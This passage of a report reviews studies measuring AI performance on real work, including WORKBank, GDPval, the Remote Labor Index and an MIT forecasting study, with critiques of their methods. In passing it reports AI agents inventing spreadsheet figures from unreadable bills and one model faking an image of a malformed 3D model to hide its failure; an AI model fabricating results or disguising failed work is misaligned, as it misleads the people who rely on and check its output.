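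Each worker began with a short spoken interview, run by the survey software, about what they did, which tools they used, how they went about the three tasks that took most of their time, and how they imagined using AI. Shao and colleagues chose speech because it is faster than typing, and put the interview first so that workers would have their real working day in mind when they rated tasks. Workers then saw tasks from their own occupation and skipped any they had never done. For each remaining task, they said how much they enjoyed it and how worried they would be about their job if AI could do the task. They then rated, from 1 to 5, how much they wanted AI to do the task for them.

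They also placed each task on the Human Agency Scale, which describes how much a person has to be involved:

- H1: the AI does the task alone.
- H2: it needs a little human input to do its best.
- H3: person and AI are equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
- H4: the AI needs human input to complete the task.
- H5: the AI can't function without continuous human involvement.

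At least two AI specialists rated each task on the same scale and rated how far current AI could automate it. Their agreement was moderate. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.54 for automation and 0.51 for the agency scale. By a common rule of thumb, even tentative conclusions require an alpha of at least 0.67.

The map of tasks uses two of these ratings: the workers' desire for automation and the specialists' view of AI's capability.

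| Zone | Workers' desire | AI capability | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation "Green Light" | High | High | 43.1% |
| Automation "Red Light" | Low | High | 31.6% |
| R&D Opportunity | High | Low | 12.7% |
| Low Priority | Low | Low | 12.6% |

In one of the tasks, a credit analyst studies an applicant's finances and decides how risky a loan would be. Suppose, using invented scores, that eight analysts rate their desire for automation as 5, 4, 4, 4, 4, 3, 3 and 2, an average of 3.6, and two AI specialists rate capability as 4 and 3, an average of 3.5. If 3 divides low from high on both axes, the task falls in the Green Light zone. If two of the analysts who answered 4 had answered 1 because they were worried about their jobs, the average desire would drop to 2.9 and the task would move to the Red Light zone, even though neither the work nor the AI had changed.

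Shifts like that are a concern in WORKBank. After allowing for differences such as age, income and attitudes to AI, Shao and colleagues found that only about 5% of the remaining variation in desire lay between tasks, and the rest lay between answers about the same task. Averaging helps, but the survey collected only about eight ratings per task. The variance within tasks was 1.254, which falls to about 0.157 for an average of eight ratings, while the variance between tasks was 0.066. On these figures, around 70% of the variation in the task averages comes from who happened to answer.

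In reply, Shao and colleagues checked 238 tasks that had a clearer signal and found that the four zones had almost the same shares as in the full set. But they selected those tasks partly because workers agreed about them, and stable overall shares don't show that any particular task is in the right zone.

The zones are also a weak basis for the advice that Shao and colleagues draw from them. 41% of the links between AI start-ups and tasks are in the Red Light and Low Priority zones, which they call a mismatch. But those zones contain 44% of all tasks, so 41% is about the share to expect if start-ups chose tasks without regard to zone.

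### What workers want and what they know

The question about desire for automation asks workers to assume that an AI system can do the task completely. Workers who think this is absurd still have to answer as if it were true, so the rating doesn't measure whether AI could do the work. It reflects other things, including enjoyment of the task and fear of losing the job, both of which are associated with less desire for automation. In arts, design and media, workers leaned towards automation for only 17% of tasks.

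What workers want affects deployment more when they choose their own tools than when management does. A credit analyst can ignore a chatbot but usually can't stop the bank from buying a lending system. Even when use is voluntary, the link between wanting automation and using AI looks weak. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation made up only 1.26% of Claude's use around the end of 2024. Shao and colleagues see this as unmet demand, but it could equally mean that people's stated wishes don't reliably predict what they will use.

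The Human Agency Scale comes closer to measuring what workers know. Shao and colleagues call the workers' answers "desired" levels, but they asked how much collaboration would be *needed* to complete the task effectively, which is a question of fact. Workers and AI specialists chose the same level for 27% of tasks, and workers chose a higher one for 47.5%. Shao and colleagues interpret this as a preference for more human control. That may be part of the reason, but a worker may also choose H4 because she knows that the figures in the file are often wrong, or because she last tried a chatbot in 2023. A forecaster would treat these reasons very differently but can't tell them apart from the ratings.

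Workers could tick reasons for their ratings, such as the need for specific domain knowledge, and in the interview they described how they carried out their main tasks. Neither axis of the map uses these descriptions, though they are probably the most useful part of WORKBank for forecasting because they could show the order of the steps and where information comes from.

### Recording the work instead

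Some of the same researchers then observed people at work for *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025). They hired 48 freelancers, three for each of 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, and used software to record every click and keystroke, with screenshots. Four AI agents (systems that carry out a series of actions on a computer) did the same tasks. A language model then divided all the recordings into named steps so that the researchers could match people's workflows with the agents'.

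People and agents shared 83% of their steps and nearly always took the shared steps in the same order, but they differed in how they did each step. Agents wrote programs for almost everything, even slides and logos, while people mostly used ordinary software such as Excel and PowerPoint. Someone who rated these tasks from an outline of the steps would have missed most of the differences between them.

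The agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than people's. One agent couldn't read scanned bills, so it made up plausible amounts and put them in a spreadsheet. Another had trouble with the company reports it had been given and looked for others online. Some of the human work was better in ways nobody had asked for. Two of the three freelancers who built a web page made it work on phones and tablets too, as clients generally expect, but none of the agents did.

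On tasks that both agents and freelancers completed, agents took 88% less time. Freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task, compared with $0.94 and $2.39 for the two agents whose costs Wang and colleagues could estimate. These figures leave out the cost of checking the work, which matters a great deal if an agent invents numbers without saying so.

About a quarter of the freelancers' workflows involved AI. People who used it for particular steps worked 24% faster than those without it, while people who handed over the whole task worked 18% slower, partly because they had to check and debug the result. The evidence for the slowdown is weak, since the reported percentages imply only about three such workflows. Wang and colleagues also suspect that less skilled workers were more likely to hand everything over. All these agents date from 2025 or earlier, so their success rates are out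 of date, but researchers could still use the recording method with current agents.

### Adding business risk

Feasibility only partly determines whether a firm automates something, as radiology showed. To try to account for the rest, Gao and Huang (2026), in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, had four language models rate each of 2,087 work activities from O\*NET for technical feasibility, from 0 to 3, and for the harm a failure could do, from 1 (a typo) to 5 (a death or a bankruptcy).

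A fixed rule turns each pair into a score between 0 and 1. An activity with top feasibility scores 1.0 if the risk is 1 or 2, 0.7 if it is 3, 0.3 if it is 4 and zero if it is 5. A task gets the score of its worst activity, and an occupation gets the average of its tasks, weighted by importance:

occupation score = Σ (weight of task × lowest activity score in task)

Suppose a task consists of collecting data (1.0), summarising it (0.7) and approving a contract (0.3). The task scores 0.3, the lowest of the three ratings, whereas a plain average would give 0.67. Using the lowest rating avoids the fault in the OECD's second pilot, where one impossible step barely lowered the score. This makes sense for predicting full automation, but it can hide large time savings. AI more than halved the hours in the ten-hour job from the first section, yet that job, treated as a single task, would score zero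 if any of the remaining human steps scored zero.

By this measure, only 41 of 923 occupations (4.4%) have high exposure, with data scientists, editors and mathematicians at the top. Gao and Huang conclude that risk protects most jobs, but they largely assumed this by choosing caps of 0.3 and zero. When they loosened or tightened the caps, the scores changed but the ranking of occupations hardly did. They define the score for an activity as the probability of full automation within one to three years, but later warn against reading the results as a forecast.

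A panel of 31 people from technology, law, ethics and management checked 100 of the activities. Their feasibility ratings put the activities in nearly the same order as the models' ratings did (a rank correlation of 0.88). For risk, the correlation was much lower, at 0.53 for the panel's 20 legal, ethics and management members. On the 34 activities that the models disagreed about most, those members rated risk 0.35 points higher than the models did. Gao and Huang attribute this to the caution of people who can be held liable. However, the same members rated risk slightly lower than the models did on activities where the models agreed.

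The unit of rating is a problem here as well. Gao and Huang removed the occupation from each activity to make the ratings consistent, but risk depends on the occupation. A mistake in checking a document could kill someone if the document is a prescription, but does little harm if it is a newsletter. People who do the work could have supplied that context, but a panel of managers and technologists can do so for only a few of the jobs.

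Different methods still rate the same work very differently. The OECD's measure puts food preparation and serving among the occupations closest to AI's current abilities. Gao and Huang give dishwashers, who belong to that group, a score of zero. One possible reason is that the OECD adds up gaps over nine capabilities, so a job that demands little in most of them has a small total gap, even if today's robots can't do the one thing it does demand.

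### How long a rating lasts

The OECD's specialists gave their second set of ratings in September 2022, about two months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. In follow-up meetings, the specialists told the OECD that ChatGPT had already overcome some of the language and reasoning difficulties they had described. The OECD published its newer capability scales in June 2025 with ratings from November 2024, so the ratings were already seven months old.

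Gao and Huang expect their feasibility ratings to need redoing within 6 to 12 months, which may be too long. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the rate Faisal reported, they grow about tenfold in a year. The four models that Gao and Huang used also came out in 2024, so their training data contained nothing about the AI systems of 2026. The panel's agreement with the ratings doesn't show that they are up to date, because a rank correlation can stay high even if every activity has become much more feasible.

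Ratings of the same occupation can differ greatly within a short time. In early 2025, WORKBank's AI specialists placed only mathematicians and one other occupation in the group that most needs continuous human involvement. In June 2026, Gao and Huang ranked mathematicians third for exposure to AI. The raters and questions were different, so not all of the change is due to progress in AI, but the 2025 rating already looks badly out of date.

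Workers' reports about their own tasks should stay useful longer than the AI ratings. An account of the steps in a loan decision, and who has to approve it, holds until the bank reorganises the work or the law changes. It would make sense to date the two kinds of information separately and renew the AI ratings much more often. This would be manageable for WORKBank, since two ratings for each of 844 tasks come to about 32 tasks per specialist, and nobody would have to interview the 1,500 workers again.

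New ratings would still be guesses based on a task description. A specialist who reads "design a web page" in 2027 may know exactly what the latest model can do and still not think of the page's phone version. Having the model do the task and practitioners grade the result would catch that omission, but it would take many more hours of practitioners' time.

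## GDPval: professionals write the tasks and grade the results

For OpenAI's GDPval test, professionals wrote tasks from their own jobs, AI models did them, and other professionals in the same occupations compared the results with human work. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) describe how they built the test and give the first scores.

### Choosing the occupations

OpenAI began with the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP), from real estate at 13.8% to information at 5.4%. Within each sector, it considered occupations that people do mostly on a computer and chose up to five with the highest total pay. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

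OpenAI had GPT-4o label every O\*NET task as digital or not. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, with more weight on frequent and important ones. Registered nurses qualified, though a nurse on a hospital ward would probably find that odd. OpenAI therefore chose the occupations using a model's ratings of task descriptions, and involved practitioners only afterwards. GDPval has no physical tasks, so its scores for nursing cover only paperwork.

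### Writing the tasks

The professionals needed at least four years of experience in their occupation and had 14 on average. They had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz, and OpenAI accepted about one in ten applicants. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and a deliverable, the finished work.

A general reviewer first checked each task. Someone from the same occupation then judged whether the task was typical of the job and whether a colleague could do it from the materials provided. A third reviewer worked with the writer on corrections. Tasks went through five human reviews on average. OpenAI's models also flagged possible faults, such as a task that seemed to take only five minutes, but the writers could overrule these flags.

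The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. OpenAI published five per occupation, 220 in all, and based the first scores on those. Half of the public tasks take a professional five hours or less, and the longest takes 100 hours.

Writers had to replace confidential details with invented ones, which may have made the data tidier than it is at work.

### From brief to verdict

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, a page from a company that tests AI models, reproduces the brief for one of the audio technicians' tasks. A five-member touring band needs a stage plot, the diagram that a venue's crew uses to set up before the band arrives. Some players hear themselves through earpieces and others through a wedge, a floor loudspeaker pointed at them. The brief lists each player's needs. For example, the drummer wants a wedge at the ten o'clock position that plays both singers'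 vocals, and the bass player also plays accordion. The plot must be a one-page PDF with the front of the stage at the bottom, numbered lists of inputs and outputs, and wedges numbered counterclockwise from stage right.

The model gets this brief and makes its PDF. A second audio technician then compares it with the human version without knowing which is which, picks the better one or calls a tie, and gives written reasons. Practitioners' knowledge helps most at this step, because a plot can look good and still send the accordion to the wrong place, and someone who has set up stages is more likely to notice.

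OpenAI ran each model three times on each of the 220 tasks and had three professionals grade each output, giving nine verdicts per task and 1,980 per model. If a model got three wins, one tie and five losses on the stage plot, its win-or-tie rate for that task would be 4/9, or 44%. A model's main score is its win-or-tie rate over all the tasks.

### How well the graders agree

Patwardhan and colleagues scored a win for the AI as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and defined the agreement between two graders as one minus the difference between their scores. Average agreement was 71%. Graders who flipped coins would agree half the time, so a single verdict is weak evidence. Averaging many verdicts gives a more reliable result, but it can't remove a bias the graders share.

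The comparison was not fully blind either, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

Each comparison took a professional more than an hour, so OpenAI also trained an automated grader based on GPT-5. It reads the request, both deliverables and a list of criteria (a rubric) that professionals wrote and checked. It agreed with human graders 66% of the time, five percentage points less often than those graders agreed with each other. It did worse on the output of OpenAI's stronger models, probably because models tend to rate their own output more highly. OpenAI does not consider it a full substitute for professionals.

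### The scores since 2025

In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest win-or-tie rate, at 47.6%. GPT-5 had 39% and the older GPT-4o had 12.5%. OpenAI created the test, so a competitor's win is some reassurance about the grading. Opus 4.1 did best on layout and appearance, and GPT-5 did best on following instructions. GPT-5's rate rose by five points when researchers told it to open its finished files and look for formatting errors, so some of its losses were easy to avoid.

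Scores then rose quickly. GPT-5.2 reached 70.9% in December 2025, according to Fortune (2025). The highest rate reported since is 84.9%, for GPT-5.5, from a news aggregator's summary, LLM Benchmark Watch's *OpenAI GPT-5.5 GA + agentic coding/math SOTA crushing Claude 4.7*. OpenAI launched its next generation in September 2026. The results tables in its *GPT-6 Astra* covered several other tests of professional work but not GDPval, perhaps because GDPval scores had little room left to rise.

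The newest scores, from late November 2026, come from Artificial Analysis, which runs the public tasks itself. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1,866 points, Meta's Muse Wonder Full 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 1,856, which is a three-way tie because the margin of error is about 26 points. The scores are Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.6 Takes Lead in Agentic Real-World Knowledge Tasks* (2026) gives the example of a 150-point lead, which means winning about 70% of the time.

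These ratings compare models with each other, not with human work. In the version that Brand and Burnham reviewed for Epoch AI in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026), another model did the judging. The newest ratings therefore can't be converted into a win-or-tie rate against professionals.

### The cost of checking

GPT-5 finished the tasks about 90 times as fast as the professionals. But someone has to check the output, and Patwardhan and colleagues worked out how much of the gain survives if a professional reviews each deliverable and redoes the failures from scratch. The expected time per task is

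T = M + R + (1 − w) × H

where *M* is the model's working time, *R* the review time, *w* the share of tasks on which the model's work is good enough, and *H* the time a professional needs without AI. They used the model's win rate for *w*. For GPT-5, *M* was about 4.5 minutes, *R* 109 minutes, *H* 404 minutes and *w* 0.39:

T = 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

The 90-fold speed-up shrinks to 1.12-fold. The same calculation in dollars lowers the cost of a task from $361 to about $307. Using GPT-4o would take longer than working without AI, because a model saves time here only if its win rate is above (M + R)/H, or about 28%.

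Putting GPT-5.5's 84.9% into the formula and changing nothing else gives a 2.3-fold speed-up. A model that never failed would reach only 3.6-fold, because review would still take almost two hours, limiting the speed-up as the human hours did in the ten-hour job.

The inputs are rough, since professionals estimated their own working times. Elsewhere the paper gives a mean of 9.5 hours for the same 220 tasks, which would raise GPT-5's speed-up to 1.24-fold. It is also too pessimistic to assume that every failure must be redone from scratch. When other professionals reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they most often judged its work acceptable but weaker than the human version, and in 23% of cases they judged its work better.

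However, the formula assumes that the reviewer catches every failure. The graders whose times went into *R* had a professional's version to compare with, which a reviewer at work would not have. The professionals also called about 3% of GPT-5's failures, or nearly 2% of all its work, catastrophic (harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a false diagnosis). If reviewers missed those cases, an average loss of roughly $3,000 per case would cancel the $54 saved per task.

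Patwardhan and colleagues also considered letting the model retry after each failure. With unlimited tries, the expected time falls to (M + R)/w, or 291 minutes for GPT-5, a 1.39-fold speed-up. This calculation assumes that every attempt has the same 39% chance of success. But METR found that GPT-5's failures cluster in particular tasks, and retrying those tasks mostly adds another review.

### What the brief already contains

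On a real job, a sound technician would have to find out that the drummer wants both singers in the wedge, probably by asking or by getting it wrong at a rehearsal. Here, the brief already includes that information. The graders rated 89% of GDPval's requests as well specified, which makes grading fairer but removes much of what takes time at work.

To test how much this matters, OpenAI researchers cut the requests to 42% of their length on average, leaving out where to find data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out the missing context. It still had only one attempt and couldn't ask questions, as a person with an unclear request normally would. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra asks when the answer could change the result, but this kind of test can't measure how useful that is because nobody answers.

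Office workers build up much of their context over months. An account manager may know that a client rejected a similar quote in spring, or that the finance department wants a different template. Brand and Burnham note that GDPval gives the model only the files it needs, without the company's policies or strategy. APEX-Agents, a test from the company Mercor, sets banking, consulting and legal tasks among duplicate files and unrelated projects. In February 2026, the best score was 30% on APEX-Agents and 74% on GDPval. The extra material may explain part of that gap, but Mercor also made its tasks deliberately hard for models.

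GDPval also leaves out communication between colleagues, proprietary software and tasks that depend heavily on tacit knowledge. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge all of these limits. No one is accountable for the work, either. A grader who prefers the AI's contract doesn't have to sign it, and might read it differently if a client could sue. Brand and Burnham say little is known about what OpenAI did to make graders judge the work as a paying customer would, rather than by its appearance. Pairwise grading can't show whether the work would satisfy a customer, because graders only say which version is better. In an MIT study, by contrast, workers graded whether AI output was good enough to use.

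Some tasks have also become easier over time. About 5% are set in a period that has now passed. One task is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model with web access can now look up what happened.

### The Remote Labor Index

The same month OpenAI's paper appeared, the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released a test made of whole freelance projects. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects for *Remote Labor Index*, mostly from freelancers on Upwork who sold samples of their past work. Each project has a client's brief, the input files and the work the freelancer delivered. The projects took 28.9 hours and cost $633 on average, with medians of 11.5 hours and $200. They include animated advertisements, 3D product models, floor plans and musical arrangements.

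Three evaluators compare the AI's version of each project with the freelancer's. They decide by majority vote whether the AI's version is at least as good and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

In October 2025 the best system, an AI agent called Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of deliverables, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. One typical failure was an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The few successes were mostly in sound editing, image generation, report writing and data charts.

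The 94.4% agreement rate that Mazeika and colleagues report for their evaluators is less impressive than it looks. Two people who each accepted 2.5% of the work at random would agree about 95% of the time, because they would both reject almost everything. The evaluators were a mix of trained workers and subject experts, and they spent an average of 11 minutes on each judgement. That is plenty of time to spot a corrupted file, but it may not be enough to find one wrong measurement in an otherwise good floor plan.

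The latest results, from July 2026, are much higher. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 (16.1% when Import AI (2026) first covered it), 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Better models explain only part of the rise. According to Brand and Burnham, the first agents had an hour per project and little of the right software. The newer agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a separate AI critic that sent work back for correction. Fable 5 has had two successors since, so its score probably understates what AI can do now.

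The center also tried an automated judge, which ranked the models almost correctly but gave GPT-5.5 17.9%, nearly three times the human figure. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a 3D bathroom model that was actually malformed. A judge could notice this only by opening the 3D file. These results are a reason to trust automated grading for the order of the models on GDPval, but not for how close they are to professionals.

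### Why the two tests disagree

For the same models, the two tests give very different scores:

| Model | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |

The grading standards explain little of the gap, since both tests measure whether the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's. The length of the work can't account for it alone either. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index take about four times as long on average as GDPval tasks, and models win less often on longer GDPval tasks, but the success rate on the Remote Labor Index doesn't fall as projects get longer.

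The kind of work probably matters most. GDPval's tasks are largely research and writing, and they usually produce documents, spreadsheets or slides. The Remote Labor Index accepts only projects that evaluators can look at or listen to in a web browser, which favours design, video, audio and 3D models. AI models have had much more trouble with those than with text. Freelance projects also often have several parts that must match. If a house looks different in each of five pictures, the client will reject the set even if each picture is good.

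The Remote Labor Index uses real projects, but it leaves out work that requires talking to the client or working in a team, so its agents also start from a complete brief. This is more realistic for a freelancer than for an employee, but even a perfect score would not show that AI could handle a client who changes her mind halfway through.

In early 2026, a forecaster could have concluded from GDPval alone that AI was about to take over most office work, or from the Remote Labor Index alone that it could do almost none of a freelancer's work. Neither set of tasks is a random sample of jobs. An accountant's work is more like the tasks in GDPval, while an animator's is more like those in the Remote Labor Index. An architect writes reports and also draws buildings, so the forecast for her job depends on how she divides her week between the two, which neither test measures.

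## The MIT study: turning workers' grades into a forecast

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index measure what AI can do at the time of the test but have no built-in way to predict later scores. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) at MIT FutureTech tried to supply one. They asked workers to grade AI's answers to tasks from their own occupations, then fitted the grades with a curve that could be extended into future years.

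The study has come out in two versions, and its title calls the findings preliminary. The March 2026 version used 17,205 grades on more than 3,000 tasks, and the July version used 60,845 grades on more than 6,000.

### How the workers graded AI

The researchers began with the 18,786 tasks in O\*NET. GPT-4 estimated how much time a text-only language model could save on each, and the researchers kept the 11,768 tasks with an estimated saving above 10%. GPT-5 then wrote six examples of each task, each up to about 150 words long. It also checked that each example needed only a text answer, included all the necessary information and covered a meaningful part of the original task.

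AI therefore wrote these tasks, whereas professionals wrote the ones in GDPval. Before grading, workers could reject an example as unrealistic or unrepresentative and get another. Checking an example takes a practitioner much less time than writing a task, which helps explain how the July version could cover about 12,000 examples.

In one of them, a restaurant's till has failed and a waiter has to write three checks for a table of five. Two checks share a plate of calamari that costs $6 at happy hour. A poor answer put the full $6 on both checks instead of $3 on each. The rest of its arithmetic was fine, but the waiter would have to redo two of the three checks.

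The answers came from 41 language models released between June 2023 and August 2025, five for each example. All the models had the same prompt and a limit of 700 words.

The researchers recruited workers in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid surveys, and required at least six months' experience in the occupation. They couldn't verify this experience for most workers, but those they could verify gave similar answers. In the spring version, they discarded about 35% of the data for reasons such as failed attention checks or implausible task times.

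Each worker graded five answers to the same example, without being told that they came from AI, and estimated how long the task would take a person. The grades describe how a hypothetical manager would see the answer:

- 1 to 3: not useful, because most or all of it needs redoing.
- 4 to 6: useful after major, moderate or minor edits.
- 7: minimally sufficient without edits.
- 8: average quality without edits.
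- 9: superior quality without edits.

The main results count any grade of 7 or more as a success.

### Waves and tides

The two images in the title describe how success depends on the length of a task. Mertens and colleagues fit the curve

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a + b × log₁₀(T)

where *P* is the chance of success and *T* is the time the task takes a person. The left side is the logarithm of the odds. The slope *b* is negative if AI does worse on longer tasks.

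With a steep slope, a model nearly always succeeds on tasks much shorter than its limit and nearly always fails on much longer ones. As models improve, the limit rises, and they quickly go from mostly failing at tasks near it to mostly succeeding. Mertens and colleagues call this a crashing wave. They use "rising tide" for the pattern with a flat slope, where a model does nearly as well on long tasks as on short ones and a better model's success rate is a few percentage points higher at every length.

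The workers' grades give a slope of −0.27 in the July version. When Mertens and colleagues fitted METR's 2025 data on software and research tasks, they got −1.08. A model that succeeds on 60% of one-hour tasks would succeed on 53% of ten-hour tasks with the MIT slope and 34% with the slope from METR's data.

Newer models raised the MIT curve but barely changed its slope, which in the spring data was −0.31 for models from 2025 and −0.32 for older ones. Larger models differed from smaller ones mainly on short tasks.

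The extra data made the curve slightly flatter than in the spring, when the slope was −0.31. They also addressed a weakness in the survey. About three quarters of the spring grades came from workers who saw the five answers in a fixed order, which can affect grades. In the July version, 79% of the grades came from workers who saw the answers in random order, and the slope for those grades alone was −0.24.

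Occupations vary a lot around the average. In the spring data, the slope was −0.93 for personal care and service, but in most job families it was not clearly different from zero. Success rates ranged from 47% for legal tasks to 73% for the text-based part of installation, maintenance and repair, though these two figures are based on only 250 and 120 grades.

### One projection by hand

To turn the curve into a forecast, Mertens and colleagues added each model's release date. With the spring estimates, which come from 8,953 grades of leading models, the equation is

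ln(P / (1 − P)) = 0.650 + 0.369 × R − 0.387 × log₁₀(T)

where *R* is the number of years from the start of 2023 to the model's release and *T* is in minutes. Each year multiplies the odds of success by e^0.369, or about 1.45.

Take a three-hour task, so that *T* is 180 and its logarithm is 2.255. For a model released in August 2025, *R* is about 2.6:

0.650 + 0.959 − 0.873 = 0.736

The odds are e^0.736, or 2.09, and the chance of success is 2.09 / 3.09, or 68%. For a model released in mid-2029, *R* is 6.5 and the sum is 2.18, which raises the odds to 8.8 and the chance of success to 90%.

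These results are close to the published ones. In the spring version, leading models succeeded on about half of three- to four-hour tasks in the second quarter of 2024 and about 65% in the third quarter of 2025. The 2025 group included some models from earlier in the year, so its success rate should be a little below the 68% for August. The spring version also forecast that AI would succeed on most text-based tasks 80% to 95% of the time by 2029.

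The July figures are slightly higher. Murray's *How will AI automation hit*, an article from MIT's business school, reports that success on 90-minute tasks rose from 60% to over 70% between the same two quarters, and that success on most text-based tasks could reach 88% to 97% by 2030. A year of progress at the spring rate would raise the earlier range of 80% to 95% to about 85% to 97%, so the forecast has hardly changed.

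All of this assumes that the trend continues. Mertens and colleagues call their projection an upper bound, because computing power may become too expensive to keep scaling up and progress in algorithms and hardware may slow. Putting other rates of progress after August 2025 into the equation shows how much this matters:

| Task length | August 2025 | Mid-2029, half the pace | Mid-2029, same pace | Mid-2029, twice the pace |
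|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 79% | 89% | 94% | 99% |
| 3 hours | 68% | 81% | 90% | 97% |
| 24 hours | 60% | 75% | 86% | 96% |

For three-hour tasks, the success rates look fairly similar, but the failure rates range from 19% down to 3%. A firm deciding whether to stop checking AI's work would care more about the failures. Even if progress continued at the same pace, AI would not reach a 99% success rate on three-hour tasks until early 2036.

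The high projected success rates also depend on the shape of the curve, because most of the observed rates are between 40% and 70%. Mertens and colleagues got similar projections with another common curve, which is some reassurance, but six quarters of data can't rule out a bend in the trend. METR's longer record has the same problem. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a forum post, fits four reasonable models to that record and finds that they match the past equally well but give very different forecasts. METR's exponential trend explains 98% of the variation in time horizons, yet *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) proposes a different curve.

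### One point on the quality scale

The forecast also depends on what counts as success. The median task in the spring data takes a person two and a half hours. About 60% of answers to a task of that length are at least minimally sufficient, 49% are at least average and 26% are superior, according to the spring estimates for all models combined.

The effect on time horizons is much larger. In the second quarter of 2024, leading models had a 50% time horizon of about three hours if a grade of 7 was enough, and nine minutes if an 8 was required. The difference is twentyfold because success rates fall very slowly as tasks get longer, so a small drop in success greatly reduces the task length at which models succeed half the time.

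For the same reason, the study's doubling time is easy to misread. Feasible task length doubles every 3.8 months, about as fast as METR's horizons have grown. From the equation, the doubling time in months is 12 × 0.301 × 0.387 / 0.369, where 0.301 is the base-10 logarithm of 2. If the slope were −1.08 instead of −0.387, the same rate of improvement in success would give a doubling time of 10.6 months. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

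The low bar is the main complaint in *Rising Tides*, a blog post about the spring version. Its author, a self-described layperson who wrote it with AI help, points out that someone still has to verify a "minimally sufficient" legal brief, which uses up some of the time saved. Mertens and colleagues accept part of this and expect that reaching the same success rates at superior quality would take several more years.

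### Why METR's curve is steeper

Some of METR's tasks take only seconds, and AI nearly always succeeds on those, which could make the curve steeper. Mertens and colleagues tested this by dropping the shortest tasks, and the slope changed only from −1.08 to −0.99.

They put more weight on the difference in subject. METR mostly uses software and research tasks with a definite right answer, while the MIT tasks come from all kinds of jobs and often have many acceptable answers. But computer and mathematical occupations in the MIT data have a slope of −0.25, about the same as other occupations. The comparison with METR isn't exact, because these jobs include tasks such as training colleagues. Still, the similar slopes suggest that the kind of test matters more than the field.

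The 700-word limit is a more likely cause. One example of a one-week task asks for a nine-month leadership programme at a manufacturer with 1,200 employees. A person would probably spend much of that week talking to managers and working out the budget. The AI writes a page or two, as it does for a half-hour task. In METR's long tasks, the AI has to do all the work, and an early mistake can ruin all the later work that depends on it.

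This fits the theory Mertens and colleagues offer for their own curve. They propose that a model can carry out a certain number of dependent steps before it makes a fatal mistake, and that the slope is steep if longer tasks contain many more of these steps. A short written answer may skip most of those steps.

Errors in the time estimates could also flatten the curve. METR timed people doing most of its tasks, although 29% of its times are experts' estimates (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). The MIT workers never did the tasks, and most gave their estimates after reading the AI's answers. *Rising Tides* questions some of the estimates, including the week for the leadership programme. The July version tests this objection with a simulation. The typical time estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to flatten METR's slope to the MIT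 one, which seems too large an error.

But the simulation leaves out grading errors. Suppose workers get one verdict in five wrong at random, and that true success falls from 90% on short tasks to 30% on long ones. Measured success would fall only from 74% to 38%, and the slope would be about half the true slope. The actual error rate is unknown, because only one worker grades each answer. Even GDPval's professional graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time. According to the blog post, graders may also be tired or generous when they read long answers, which would flatten the curve further.

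METR's own curve isn't steep everywhere either. Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a straight line, and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. But this flat stretch doesn't explain the MIT result, because most of the MIT tasks take between 20 minutes and 10 hours, where METR's curve is mostly steep.

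### The models of 2026

The newest model in the MIT data came out in August 2025, so the data can't show whether later models fit the projection. The spring equation gives a testable prediction that a model released at the end of 2026 should succeed on about 78% of three-hour tasks.

Other tests suggest that the MIT rate is too low. On GDPval, the win-or-tie rate went from 39% for GPT-5 to 84.9% for GPT-5.5 in less than a year. The odds rose almost ninefold, which would take about six years at the MIT rate. On the Remote Labor Index, the same two models went from 1.7% to 6.3%, which would take nearly four years at that rate, though part of that gain came from better software and more time. The comparison is also rough because noisy grades would make progress look slower in the MIT data, just as they flatten the slope.

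Progress on software tasks has also been faster than the older trend. In January, METR (2026) revised its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, and Faisal more recently reported 3.6 months, or about 110 days. In the forum post *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster gives a median guess of 24 hours for the best time horizon at the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours early in the year, and the latest models are at roughly a working week, which is the top of that range.

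METR's estimates of the longest horizons are imprecise because it has few tasks that the best models fail. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends METR's trend and follows METR's rule of excluding any model with a horizon above 16 hours. Still, none of this evidence suggests the slowdown that Mertens and colleagues had in mind when they called their projection an upper bound. Their projection now looks more like a cautious estimate of what AI can do on these tasks.

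### Success rates are not shares of jobs

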